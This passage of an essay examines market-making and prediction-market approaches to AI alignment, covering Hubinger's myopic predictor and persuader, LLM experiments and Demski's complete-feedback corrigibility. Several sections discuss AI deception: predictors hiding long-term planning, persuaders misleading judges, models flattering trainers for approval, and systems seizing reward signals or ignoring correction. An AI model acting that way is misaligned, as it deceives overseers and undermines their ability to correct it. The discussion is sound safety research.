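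Katja Grace had earlier suggested buying the truth from a liar by paying him whenever his information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work, because the liar would split his information into tiny pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger accepts the objection for a liar who plans ahead, and his design requires myopia.

The predictor has to be myopic too, because its predictions affect which arguments the persuader chooses and therefore what the judge ends up believing. A predictor that planned ahead could make an early prediction that draws out one-sided arguments and leaves the judge nearly certain, which would make the judge easier to predict. The newsletter's forecaster had a similar incentive, since he earned more when Harbour Bank's fate was easier to predict. Hubinger wants the predictor to behave like a counterfactual oracle, which has no reason to steer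 the outcome.

Debate needs a weaker kind of myopia. A debater may plan ahead within a debate, but it must not lose one debate to gain something in a later one. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to tell whether a model's planning stops at the end of a debate. Checking whether it plans several steps ahead at all should be easier, and he considers this the main advantage of his proposal.

A person would check the predictor using tools for examining its internal workings, along with the predictor's own answers. A predictor that was already deceptive could give misleading answers, so the plan depends on catching any long-term planning as soon as it appears.

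One commenter on the post doubts that training can produce the required persuader. In his example, the judge must say how many coins in a large set came up heads, but can look at only one coin at a time. She counts half a head for every coin she hasn't seen.

The persuader earns nothing if the predictor already predicts everything it will reveal, but when the persuader reveals coins unpredictably, each one moves the prediction a little and earns a reward. Training may therefore favour a persuader that stays unpredictable, and the predictions may never settle. Hubinger replies that such a persuader takes account of how its habits shape the predictor's training, which a myopic model in his sense would not do. He suggests extra checks during training to keep the persuader myopic, but says it is unknown whether they would work.

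### Opinions that settle in the wrong place

The same example shows that the judge's final opinion can be wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose 70 of 100 coins came up heads, and there is time to reveal only ten, seven of which are heads. The judge assumes that half of the 90 coins she hasn't seen are heads, so she adds 45 to the seven and answers 52. A predictor that can see all the coins should still predict 52, because it is rewarded for matching her answer.

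Some questions would take people far longer to settle than any in training. Another commenter imagines asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. A few rounds of argument would mostly draw out her existing beliefs, and people are still debating the question centuries later. If every exchange in training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor may learn to report what people think after that many rounds. Hubinger would end each exchange only when the predictions had stopped changing. But he says nobody can yet tell what a trained model would do with a question that takes people longer to settle than any it has seen.

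A persuader can also make an opinion settle by getting the judge to ignore later messages. Suppose its first message convinces the auditor that the bank is bankrupt and that every later message will be a forgery. The prediction falls from 60% to 5%, and the persuader earns 0.55. Because the auditor ignores everything after that, the predictions stay at 5% and the procedure treats the question as settled. The commenter who raised this problem notes that debate seems to have the same problem.

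Hubinger acknowledges that the judge may find some falsehoods more convincing than any true argument, even after she has heard all the replies. His general answer is that the persuader gains nothing from a falsehood if she will later hear a convincing reply. The predictor forecasts her final belief, so once it has learned to account for the reply, the falsehood no longer changes its forecast. This works only if a convincing reply exists, the persuader finds it and there is time to present it.

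### Cross-examination

To make replies easier to find, Hubinger would save a copy of the persuader with every argument. In later rounds, the persuader could question this copy and examine its internal workings.

Suppose the claim that an insurer covers Harbour Bank's bad loan is a lie. In round 3, the persuader asks the saved copy who the insurer is, and the copy gives two different names. If showing this to the auditor lowers the prediction from 80% to 15%, the persuader earns 0.65, whereas raising the policy's exclusion earns 0.05. A myopic persuader has no reason to protect its earlier lie. After enough such cases, the predictor learns to disregard lies that the persuader will expose, so such lies stop earning rewards.

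Cross-examination deters only lies that someone can catch, and a true statement can mislead too. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance. One piece of information raises her estimate to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%.

Suppose she pays the seller according to how much she thinks his information has improved her forecast, measured by the logarithmic score. If she reads the claim alone, she values it at about 0.31. If she also reads the context, she values the two together at 0.04, so the seller leaves out the context.

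Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose waiting until the person has read everything, then paying for each contribution according to how much she now thinks it improved her decision. They describe this as a way to extend market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. At her final estimate of 20%, the claim alone is worth about −0.05, because moving to 40% made her forecast worse, while the context is worth 0.09. Unlike Hubinger's persuader, a contributor earns nothing for changing her mind in a way she later regrets.

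The method can still fail if defending the truth costs more than it gains. In another of their examples, a good argument supports the better of two options, which is worth 1 more than the other. A cheap objection makes the argument look wrong, and answering the objection would cost 100. Nobody would pay 100 to gain 1, so nobody offers the argument. An accusation of fraud at Harbour Bank could work the same way, because it may take a minute to make and months of accounting to disprove.

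### A judge who consults the predictor

A debate can also settle some questions that would take the judge too long to work through. Suppose she can add only two numbers at a time and has to add up a list of 1,024. If one debater gives a false total, the other can point to the half of the list where the error lies, then to the wrong quarter, and so on, until they reach a single number after ten steps. In Hubinger's basic procedure, she has no reason to trust the persuader's claims about half the list, so she would need to check 1,023 additions.

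Hubinger answers that the persuader could quote the predictor's answers for the two halves of the list, so the judge would only have to add them. Suppose the predictor is already right about single numbers. If it gives a wrong sum for two numbers, the persuader can correct it and earn a reward, so the predictor learns the right sum. It can then learn the sums of four numbers, eight numbers and so on, up to the whole list.

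This works because each answer depends on answers to shorter questions. A commenter points out that other answers may depend on each other in a circle. The predictor might claim that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. Both claims are false, but each supports the other, so a judge who checks only that they agree will accept both.

A judge who relies on predictions of her own verdict can therefore make a false answer stable, much as the regulator did when he declared banks insolvent based on their market price. Hubinger thinks she could, in theory, avoid circular arguments by accepting only arguments that lead to smaller questions. The commenter doubts that people could do this in practice, because most questions outside mathematics have no obvious smaller version. He also thinks circular arguments are less of a problem in debate, where an opponent can point out the circle if it is short enough.

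### Experiments with language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024), a small first implementation, showed that freely available language models could play the roles, but Holmes did not train the models or evaluate how well the method works.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested the procedure on 16 models from three families. In each test, the same model played both roles. As the market maker, it gave an answer, its reasons and a probability. As the trader, it wrote an argument intended to change that probability as much as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 20 points of each other. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and final answers.

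The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), moral dilemmas from online forums (Scruples), general knowledge and reasoning (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral intuitions and fairness (two parts of a collection called ETHICS). The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
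| GPT | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The largest fall was 3.5 points, and the largest gain was 20.1. Some averages depend heavily on one model. For example, the largest Llama model gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three gained 1 point on average.

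Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more from its own starting point.

These gains do not show that the trader's arguments helped. A model that answers a question several times may improve just from having more chances to reconsider. A fairer comparison would give the market maker the same number of attempts without a trader. The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts probabilities of 45%, 52% and 60% as settled even though the answer has changed from "no" to "yes".

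More importantly, the experiments have no separate judge. Hubinger's predictor forecasts what a person will finally believe, whereas this market maker gives its own estimate, which Gho and colleagues score against known answers. The results therefore show how accurate a model is after reading arguments meant to change its estimate. But the researchers only instructed the trader to be persuasive, without training it on which arguments succeeded, and they leave its possible use of deception to future work.

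To test whether market making keeps a human judge accurate, researchers would need to have people answer questions with known answers after reading arguments from a persuader trained to move the predictions. A comparison group would study the same questions for the same length of time without the persuader. If the group that read the arguments did worse, the arguments would be misleading people. Researchers couldn't detect this from the predictor's loss, because a predictor can forecast misled judges just as accurately as well-informed ones.

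## Treating the judge as one more trader

Abram Demski proposes treating a judge's ruling as a very large trade. Trading and judging seem like different activities, even when a UMA voter does both, because a trader makes a prediction and a judge's ruling settles it.

### A ruling as an offer to buy

Suppose Ann buys 100 shares in Harbour Bank's failure at 40 cents each. Bob sells them to her "short", so he takes her $40 now and owes her 100 shares. A judge with unlimited money then decides that the bank has failed and offers to buy or sell any number of shares at $1 each.

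Ann sells her shares to the judge for $100, and Bob pays the judge $100 for the shares he owes. Ann has gained $60, Bob has lost $60, and the judge has broken even. An ordinary payout would have had the same effect. If the judge decides instead that the bank is sound, she offers any number of shares at $0 each. Ann's shares are then worthless, and Bob keeps the $40.

A judge can be weaker than this in two ways. She can stop at a price below $1, or she can run out of money. The logarithmic traders from the first section show what difference this makes, because the market price is then the average of everyone's beliefs weighted by wealth. Suppose the other traders have $300 in total and an average belief of 20%:

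| Judge's money | Price if she is certain | Price if she believes 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| $100 | 40 cents | 32.5 cents |
| $300 | 60 cents | 45 cents |
| $2,700 | 92 cents | 65 cents |
| Unlimited | $1 | 70 cents |

The judge looks like a trader with a strong opinion when she has $100, but she settles the bet when she has unlimited money and no doubts. The table shows no point at which prediction turns into evidence, and Demski concludes that the two differ only in degree.

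Demski separates traders by their motives instead. An investor buys a claim in order to sell it for more later. A collector buys it for what he thinks it is worth and doesn't mind losing money. The proof checker that serves as a logical inductor's judge is a pure collector. Demski also imagines traders that buy claims with simple descriptions, on the theory that simple claims are more often true. These traders are mostly collectors, but they profit whenever a stronger judge agrees with them.

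Demski thinks investors' profits ultimately depend on collectors. In a market with only investors, traders would have nothing to predict except the market's later prices. UMA voters who care only about matching the majority are in much the same position.

One reader asked Demski to explain the idea in terms of belief and probability, without the buying and selling. He replied that "the market analogy is a very strong one" and that probabilities really are meant to be market prices.

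### Evidence that falls short of certainty

The idea of a weak judge has a philosophical background. In the standard Bayesian account, evidence is something a person becomes certain of. For example, someone who sees a queue outside the bank gives "there is a queue" a probability of 100% and adjusts her other beliefs to fit.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out that experience often doesn't make us certain of anything. Suppose an inspector drives past Harbour Bank at dusk and thinks she sees a queue. Her probability for a queue rises from 20% to 70%. She believes the bank has a 50% chance of failing if there is a queue and a 10% chance if there isn't. Jeffrey's rule gives her new probability of failure as

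P(failure | queue) × 0.7 + P(failure | no queue) × 0.3 = 0.35 + 0.03 = 38%.

Before the drive it was 18%, and certainty about the queue would have raised it to 50%. The rule assumes that the glimpse is evidence about the bank only through what it shows about the queue.

A traditional Bayesian can reply that the inspector did become certain of something, namely that it looked to her as if there was a queue. Updating on that gives the same numbers if the street is about 9.3 times as likely to look that way when there is a queue as when there isn't. But she would have needed a probability in advance for every way the street might look at dusk, which real people don't have.

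Jeffrey's wider view, radical probabilism, is that no belief has to become certain. In Demski's market, the glimpse is a trader that pushes the price of "there is a queue" to 70 cents and then stops. Other traders use the relation between queues and failures to move the price of failure to 38 cents. If someone later walks past the bank and finds the street empty, a stronger trader pushes the queue price back down, and the glimpse loses money.

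### Unlimited money and rulings that stand

Demski argues that giving the proof checker unlimited money does no harm, even though a trader with unlimited money could set any price she liked. The checker moves a price to $1 or to zero and leaves it there. As with Ann and Bob, money passes from the traders who were wrong to those who were right, and nobody can get rich at the checker's expense.

He thinks the same holds for some softer judges. A trader could decide that a claim is worth at least 5 cents and buy any shares offered for less. If the trader never changes this rule, nobody can buy shares from this trader and sell them back at a higher price.

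If two traders with unlimited money disagree, anyone can profit from them without limit. Suppose the proof checker refutes the claim and offers shares for nothing, while the other trader still pays 5 cents a share. Anyone can take a million shares from the checker, sell them to the other trader for $50,000, and do it again. Demski notes that these two traders can't both have unlimited money.

This kind of safety is weaker than the logical induction criterion. A market that forever prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents fails that criterion, but a trader who enforces a constant price of 50 cents never loses money to people who trade only with him. Demski leaves the exact definition open.

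He also admits that we call one trader the judge because we trust it, and that this choice comes from outside the market. We can't tell from the prices that the proof checker deserves unlimited money and the clerk at the banking regulator doesn't.

### What a change of mind costs

If we trust the wrong judge, traders can profit from his reversals without risking a loss. Suppose the clerk has unlimited money, and on Monday he fixes the price of "Harbour Bank has failed" at $1. A trader sells him 10,000 shares short for $10,000. If the ruling stands, the trader can buy the shares back at $1 each and lose nothing. If the clerk changes his mind on Friday and sells at zero, the trader gets the shares back for nothing and keeps the $10,000.

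The trader can then take another 10,000 shares for free. They are worth $10,000 if the clerk reverses himself again, and the trader loses nothing if the clerk doesn't.

Betting against the current ruling is therefore free, and it pays at every reversal. The trader can make the bet as large as he likes, so even one reversal can pay any amount. If the clerk keeps changing his mind, a trader who always bets 10,000 shares against his current ruling makes unlimited gains without risking any money.

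Traders then have a strong reason to cause the reversals. A cap on holdings limited what the payroll company's staff could gain by interfering, but here holdings cost nothing and have no limit. If a $5,000 bribe makes a reversal one percentage point more likely, the bribe is worthwhile for any trader who holds more than 500,000 shares.

An honest judge also changes her mind. This isn't a problem if she states her real probability and her changes aren't predictable. A trader who sells short at 60 cents gains if she later moves to 30 cents and loses if she moves to 90, but if she has used her evidence well, his expected profit is zero. For the same reason, a judge who says 99% should later fall to 1% no more than about one time in 99. But once she has fixed a price at exactly $1, she can only lower it, so traders know which way to bet.

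The clerk's limited budget limits the damage his reversals can do. If he has only $1,000, he can lose at most that much, after which his opinions no longer affect the price. This improves on the original framework in one respect, because a clerk who trades with his own money can contradict himself without disturbing the prices of theorems. But his correct rulings also have less effect on the price, since richer traders can hold it somewhere else.

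### Judges that reverse themselves

Proof checkers very rarely withdraw a theorem, but many other judges revise their rulings. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of employment or economic growth and correct it as more data arrive. Appeal courts overturn verdicts. Newspapers print corrections, and the Institute for the Study of War corrected its map of Myrnohrad.

Betting platforms mostly protect themselves by paying each bet only once. This stops a bettor from collecting twice from the same map, but the bettor can still profit from a mistake that lasts until the payout is final. Correcting the map could not recover the money already paid out on the Myrnohrad bet.

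Paying once also leaves the period before the ruling unprotected. Suppose a large UMA voter writes on Discord that he is leaning towards "yes", then says the next day that he prefers "no". The price may rise and then fall, and anyone who knew his plans could profit from both movements, whatever the final verdict.

Even when an agency has good reasons to revise a figure, the revision makes it harder to settle a market that needs a final answer. One solution is to open two markets, one on the first estimate and another on the figure as it stands a year later. The judge then rules only once on each market, and the gap between the two prices shows which way traders expect the revision to go.

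### A trainer who can insert any trader

Demski is interested in weak judges because of a problem in training AI systems. Developers can train a model on mathematical problems because they can check the answers. On many other questions, feedback on an answer is about as unreliable as the reasoning that led to it. He thinks a system for such questions should treat each argument as a judgement, which supports some conclusions but can itself be wrong.

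He calls feedback complete if the person training the system can insert any trader into its market. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies only rewards. Many hypotheses fit the same rewards, and one of them is "whatever the trainer will reward is good". A system that believes this has a reason to deceive the trainer or seize control of the reward signal. No reward can count against the hypothesis, because it predicts every reward correctly. With complete feedback, the trainer can insert a trader that bets against the hypothesis itself.

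Traders can bet only on claims, not on each other, but an inserted trader can oppose an unwanted trader by reversing its orders. If the unwanted trader buys 50 shares, the inserted one sells 50. The designers could also let the trainer change the traders' wealth directly.

Demski sees this as a weak form of corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. In his example, the system predicts that the user will soon tell it that staying still is best, so it stays still immediately. A user who doesn't want that can word the instruction as "stay still from now until I tell you otherwise".

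However, the system should not trust all the feedback it expects. Suppose the trainer would approve a risky plan 30% of the time if a model describes it plainly and 90% of the time if the model describes it flatteringly. If the model treats all expected approval as evidence that the plan is good, it has a reason to choose the flattering description. Demski wants the trainer to teach the model not to count approval won by manipulation. He calls feedback legitimate when nobody has obtained it that way, and he wants the model to work to keep it legitimate.

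He admits that this doesn't remove the problem. A hypothesis that starts with enough weight might buy claims that lead the model to manipulate the trainer, who then rewards the hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts with a tenth of the market's money and each approval multiplies its wealth relative to the others' by 1.5. After ten approvals it holds about 87%. The trainer can stop this by inserting a trader to oppose the hypothesis, but only if he notices the manipulation, which he won't if it is successful.

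Demski treats this as a separate problem, in which hypotheses pursue their own aims inside the system. He claims that complete feedback is necessary for safety, but not that it is sufficient. He supports the claim of necessity with examples of bad hypotheses that limited feedback can't rule out, which are suggestive but don't prove it.

The trainer is also a judge who can change his mind, since he may insert a trader on Monday and its opposite on Friday. If both traders had unlimited money, other traders could profit from the change in the way described above. A very large budget also rewards anyone who can get the trainer to change his mind, but a small one makes correction slow.

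Demski names two open questions. The first is what a system with complete feedback can be guaranteed to learn, which he expects some modified version of the logical induction criterion to answer. The second is about legitimacy. A system that discounts corrupt feedback might alter itself to ignore future feedback that it considers corrupt, which would be very bad if it judged wrongly. For example, the trainer might read a critical newspaper article and tell the system to stop what it is doing. If the system regards the article as manipulation, it may disregard the instruction. But if it accepts every instruction, it again has an incentive to flatter the trainer. Demski doesn't know whether one design can avoid both problems.

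### Whether a predictor needs correcting at all

Readers raised several objections. One asked for the mathematics, including how inserting a trader amounts to feedback and whether ordinary reinforcement learning fits the same scheme. Demski agreed that the idea, which he had first written as a short private message, needed a better explanation.

Another objected that logical induction is about beliefs, while corrigibility is about desires, and that it would be strange to want the power to make a machine believe the sky is green. Demski answered that a market can also trade in claims about what is desirable, and that beliefs need oversight too when they affect the world. Users can turn a system that only predicts into something like an agent by asking it what would happen if they took various actions.

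The commenter suggested calling a system purely epistemic if its training depends only on whether things are true or false, not on whether they are good or bad. Demski thought such training still couldn't exclude a hypothesis that predicts accurately and sometimes chooses a prediction for its effect. The commenter replied that the predicting part could be a model too limited to represent such a hypothesis, such as a network of variables linked by probabilities, while the planning happened elsewhere in the system.

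Restricting the model seems to reduce the danger of schemers inside it. But the newsletter's forecaster could profit from a false forecast without any hidden schemer, and a restricted model can still choose badly between two forecasts that would each come true.

The commenter also asked whether tampering would still be a problem for a system that uses its present goals to evaluate the futures it predicts, instead of trying to collect a reward. Such a system gains nothing by seizing the reward signal, because the signal has no value under its present goals. It still has to get those goals from somewhere, though, and if it learns them from a trainer, it could influence the trainer while it is learning.

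### Intuitions that correct one another

Philosophy has no proof checker, and few events settle its questions. People test theories against their intuitions, such as that it would be wrong to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Demski thinks such an intuition is a weak judge. It counts against a theory that conflicts with it, but other intuitions can outweigh it. On this view, logical induction describes how fallible judgements can correct each other over time.

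One commenter objects that this leaves only people's initial intuitions to ground the final conclusions. Traders in mathematics face the same proofs even if they start with very different beliefs, but people with different philosophical intuitions seem bound to reach different conclusions, even on subjects that ought to have an objective answer, such as how to make rational decisions.

A small calculation supports him. Two people each run a market with the same two logarithmic traders, a good one that always assigns 80% to the truth and a useless one that always assigns 50%. The first person initially gives the good trader 10% of the money, and the second gives it 90%. Each settled claim multiplies the ratio of the good trader's wealth to the useless trader's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. After ten settled claims, the good trader has about 92% of the money in the first market and 99.9% in the second.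 If no claim is ever settled, its shares stay at 10% and 90%.

Philosophers can show one another contradictions and correct factual mistakes, so their disagreement would probably shrink somewhat. But two consistent and well-informed people may still weigh their intuitions differently, and then the market gives neither a reason to change their view. The commenter adds that accepting this method amounts to assuming there is no objective answer about rational choice. He considers that possible but unlikely, so he thinks a method shouldn't assume it.

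DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, also objects to using intuitions in this way, but for a different reason. He distinguishes intuitions about what to do from intuitions about reasons. In his example, a stranger who has proved that he always tells the truth asks for the $5,000 you were about to give to a malaria charity. The stranger says he will roll a trillion-sided die and, if it shows a seven, turn the whole accessible universe into a utopia. Most people feel strongly that they shouldn't pay.

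According to DiGiovanni, this feeling can't justify refusing, because "I shouldn't pay" only claims that there are good reasons not to, and those reasons have to justify the refusal. One possible reason is that a utopia isn't a trillion times better than saving a life, and we can ask whether that is plausible without thinking about the stranger. If it isn't, and no other reason holds up, the feeling doesn't give us a further reason to refuse.

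The feeling might still predict a reason that nobody has found yet. DiGiovanni accepts this in principle but thinks the evidence is weak, because people rarely get clear feedback on such hunches. He would change his mind if well-designed studies found that some people's hunches tended to be right. In the market's terms, an intuition about what to do is a trader with no record of profits, so it shouldn't receive much money.

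He gives intuitions about reasons a different role. "It is arbitrary to treat two symmetrical outcomes as unequally likely" is a standard rather than a prediction, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask how reliable it is. In comments elsewhere, DiGiovanni adds that such a starting point needs no further justification but can still be mistaken. For example, someone may find a principle obvious only because she has misunderstood it, and will change her mind once it is clarified.

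This protects reasons from verdicts, but it doesn't answer the objection about grounding. People also disagree about which reasons are compelling. For example, they disagree about whether the value of good outcomes has an upper limit, and some people on each side find their answer obvious. If there is a fact about who is right, then one side's sense of what is obvious is wrong, and the question of reliability returns.

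Some tests of a judge don't require knowing the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for the moral judgements worth relying on. The person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. A UMA voter who spends five minutes on a dispute may fail the first condition, a reporter whom bettors have threatened fails the second, and a voter who holds shares fails the third. But two people could meet every condition, think carefully about the stranger and his die, and still disagree about whether to pay.
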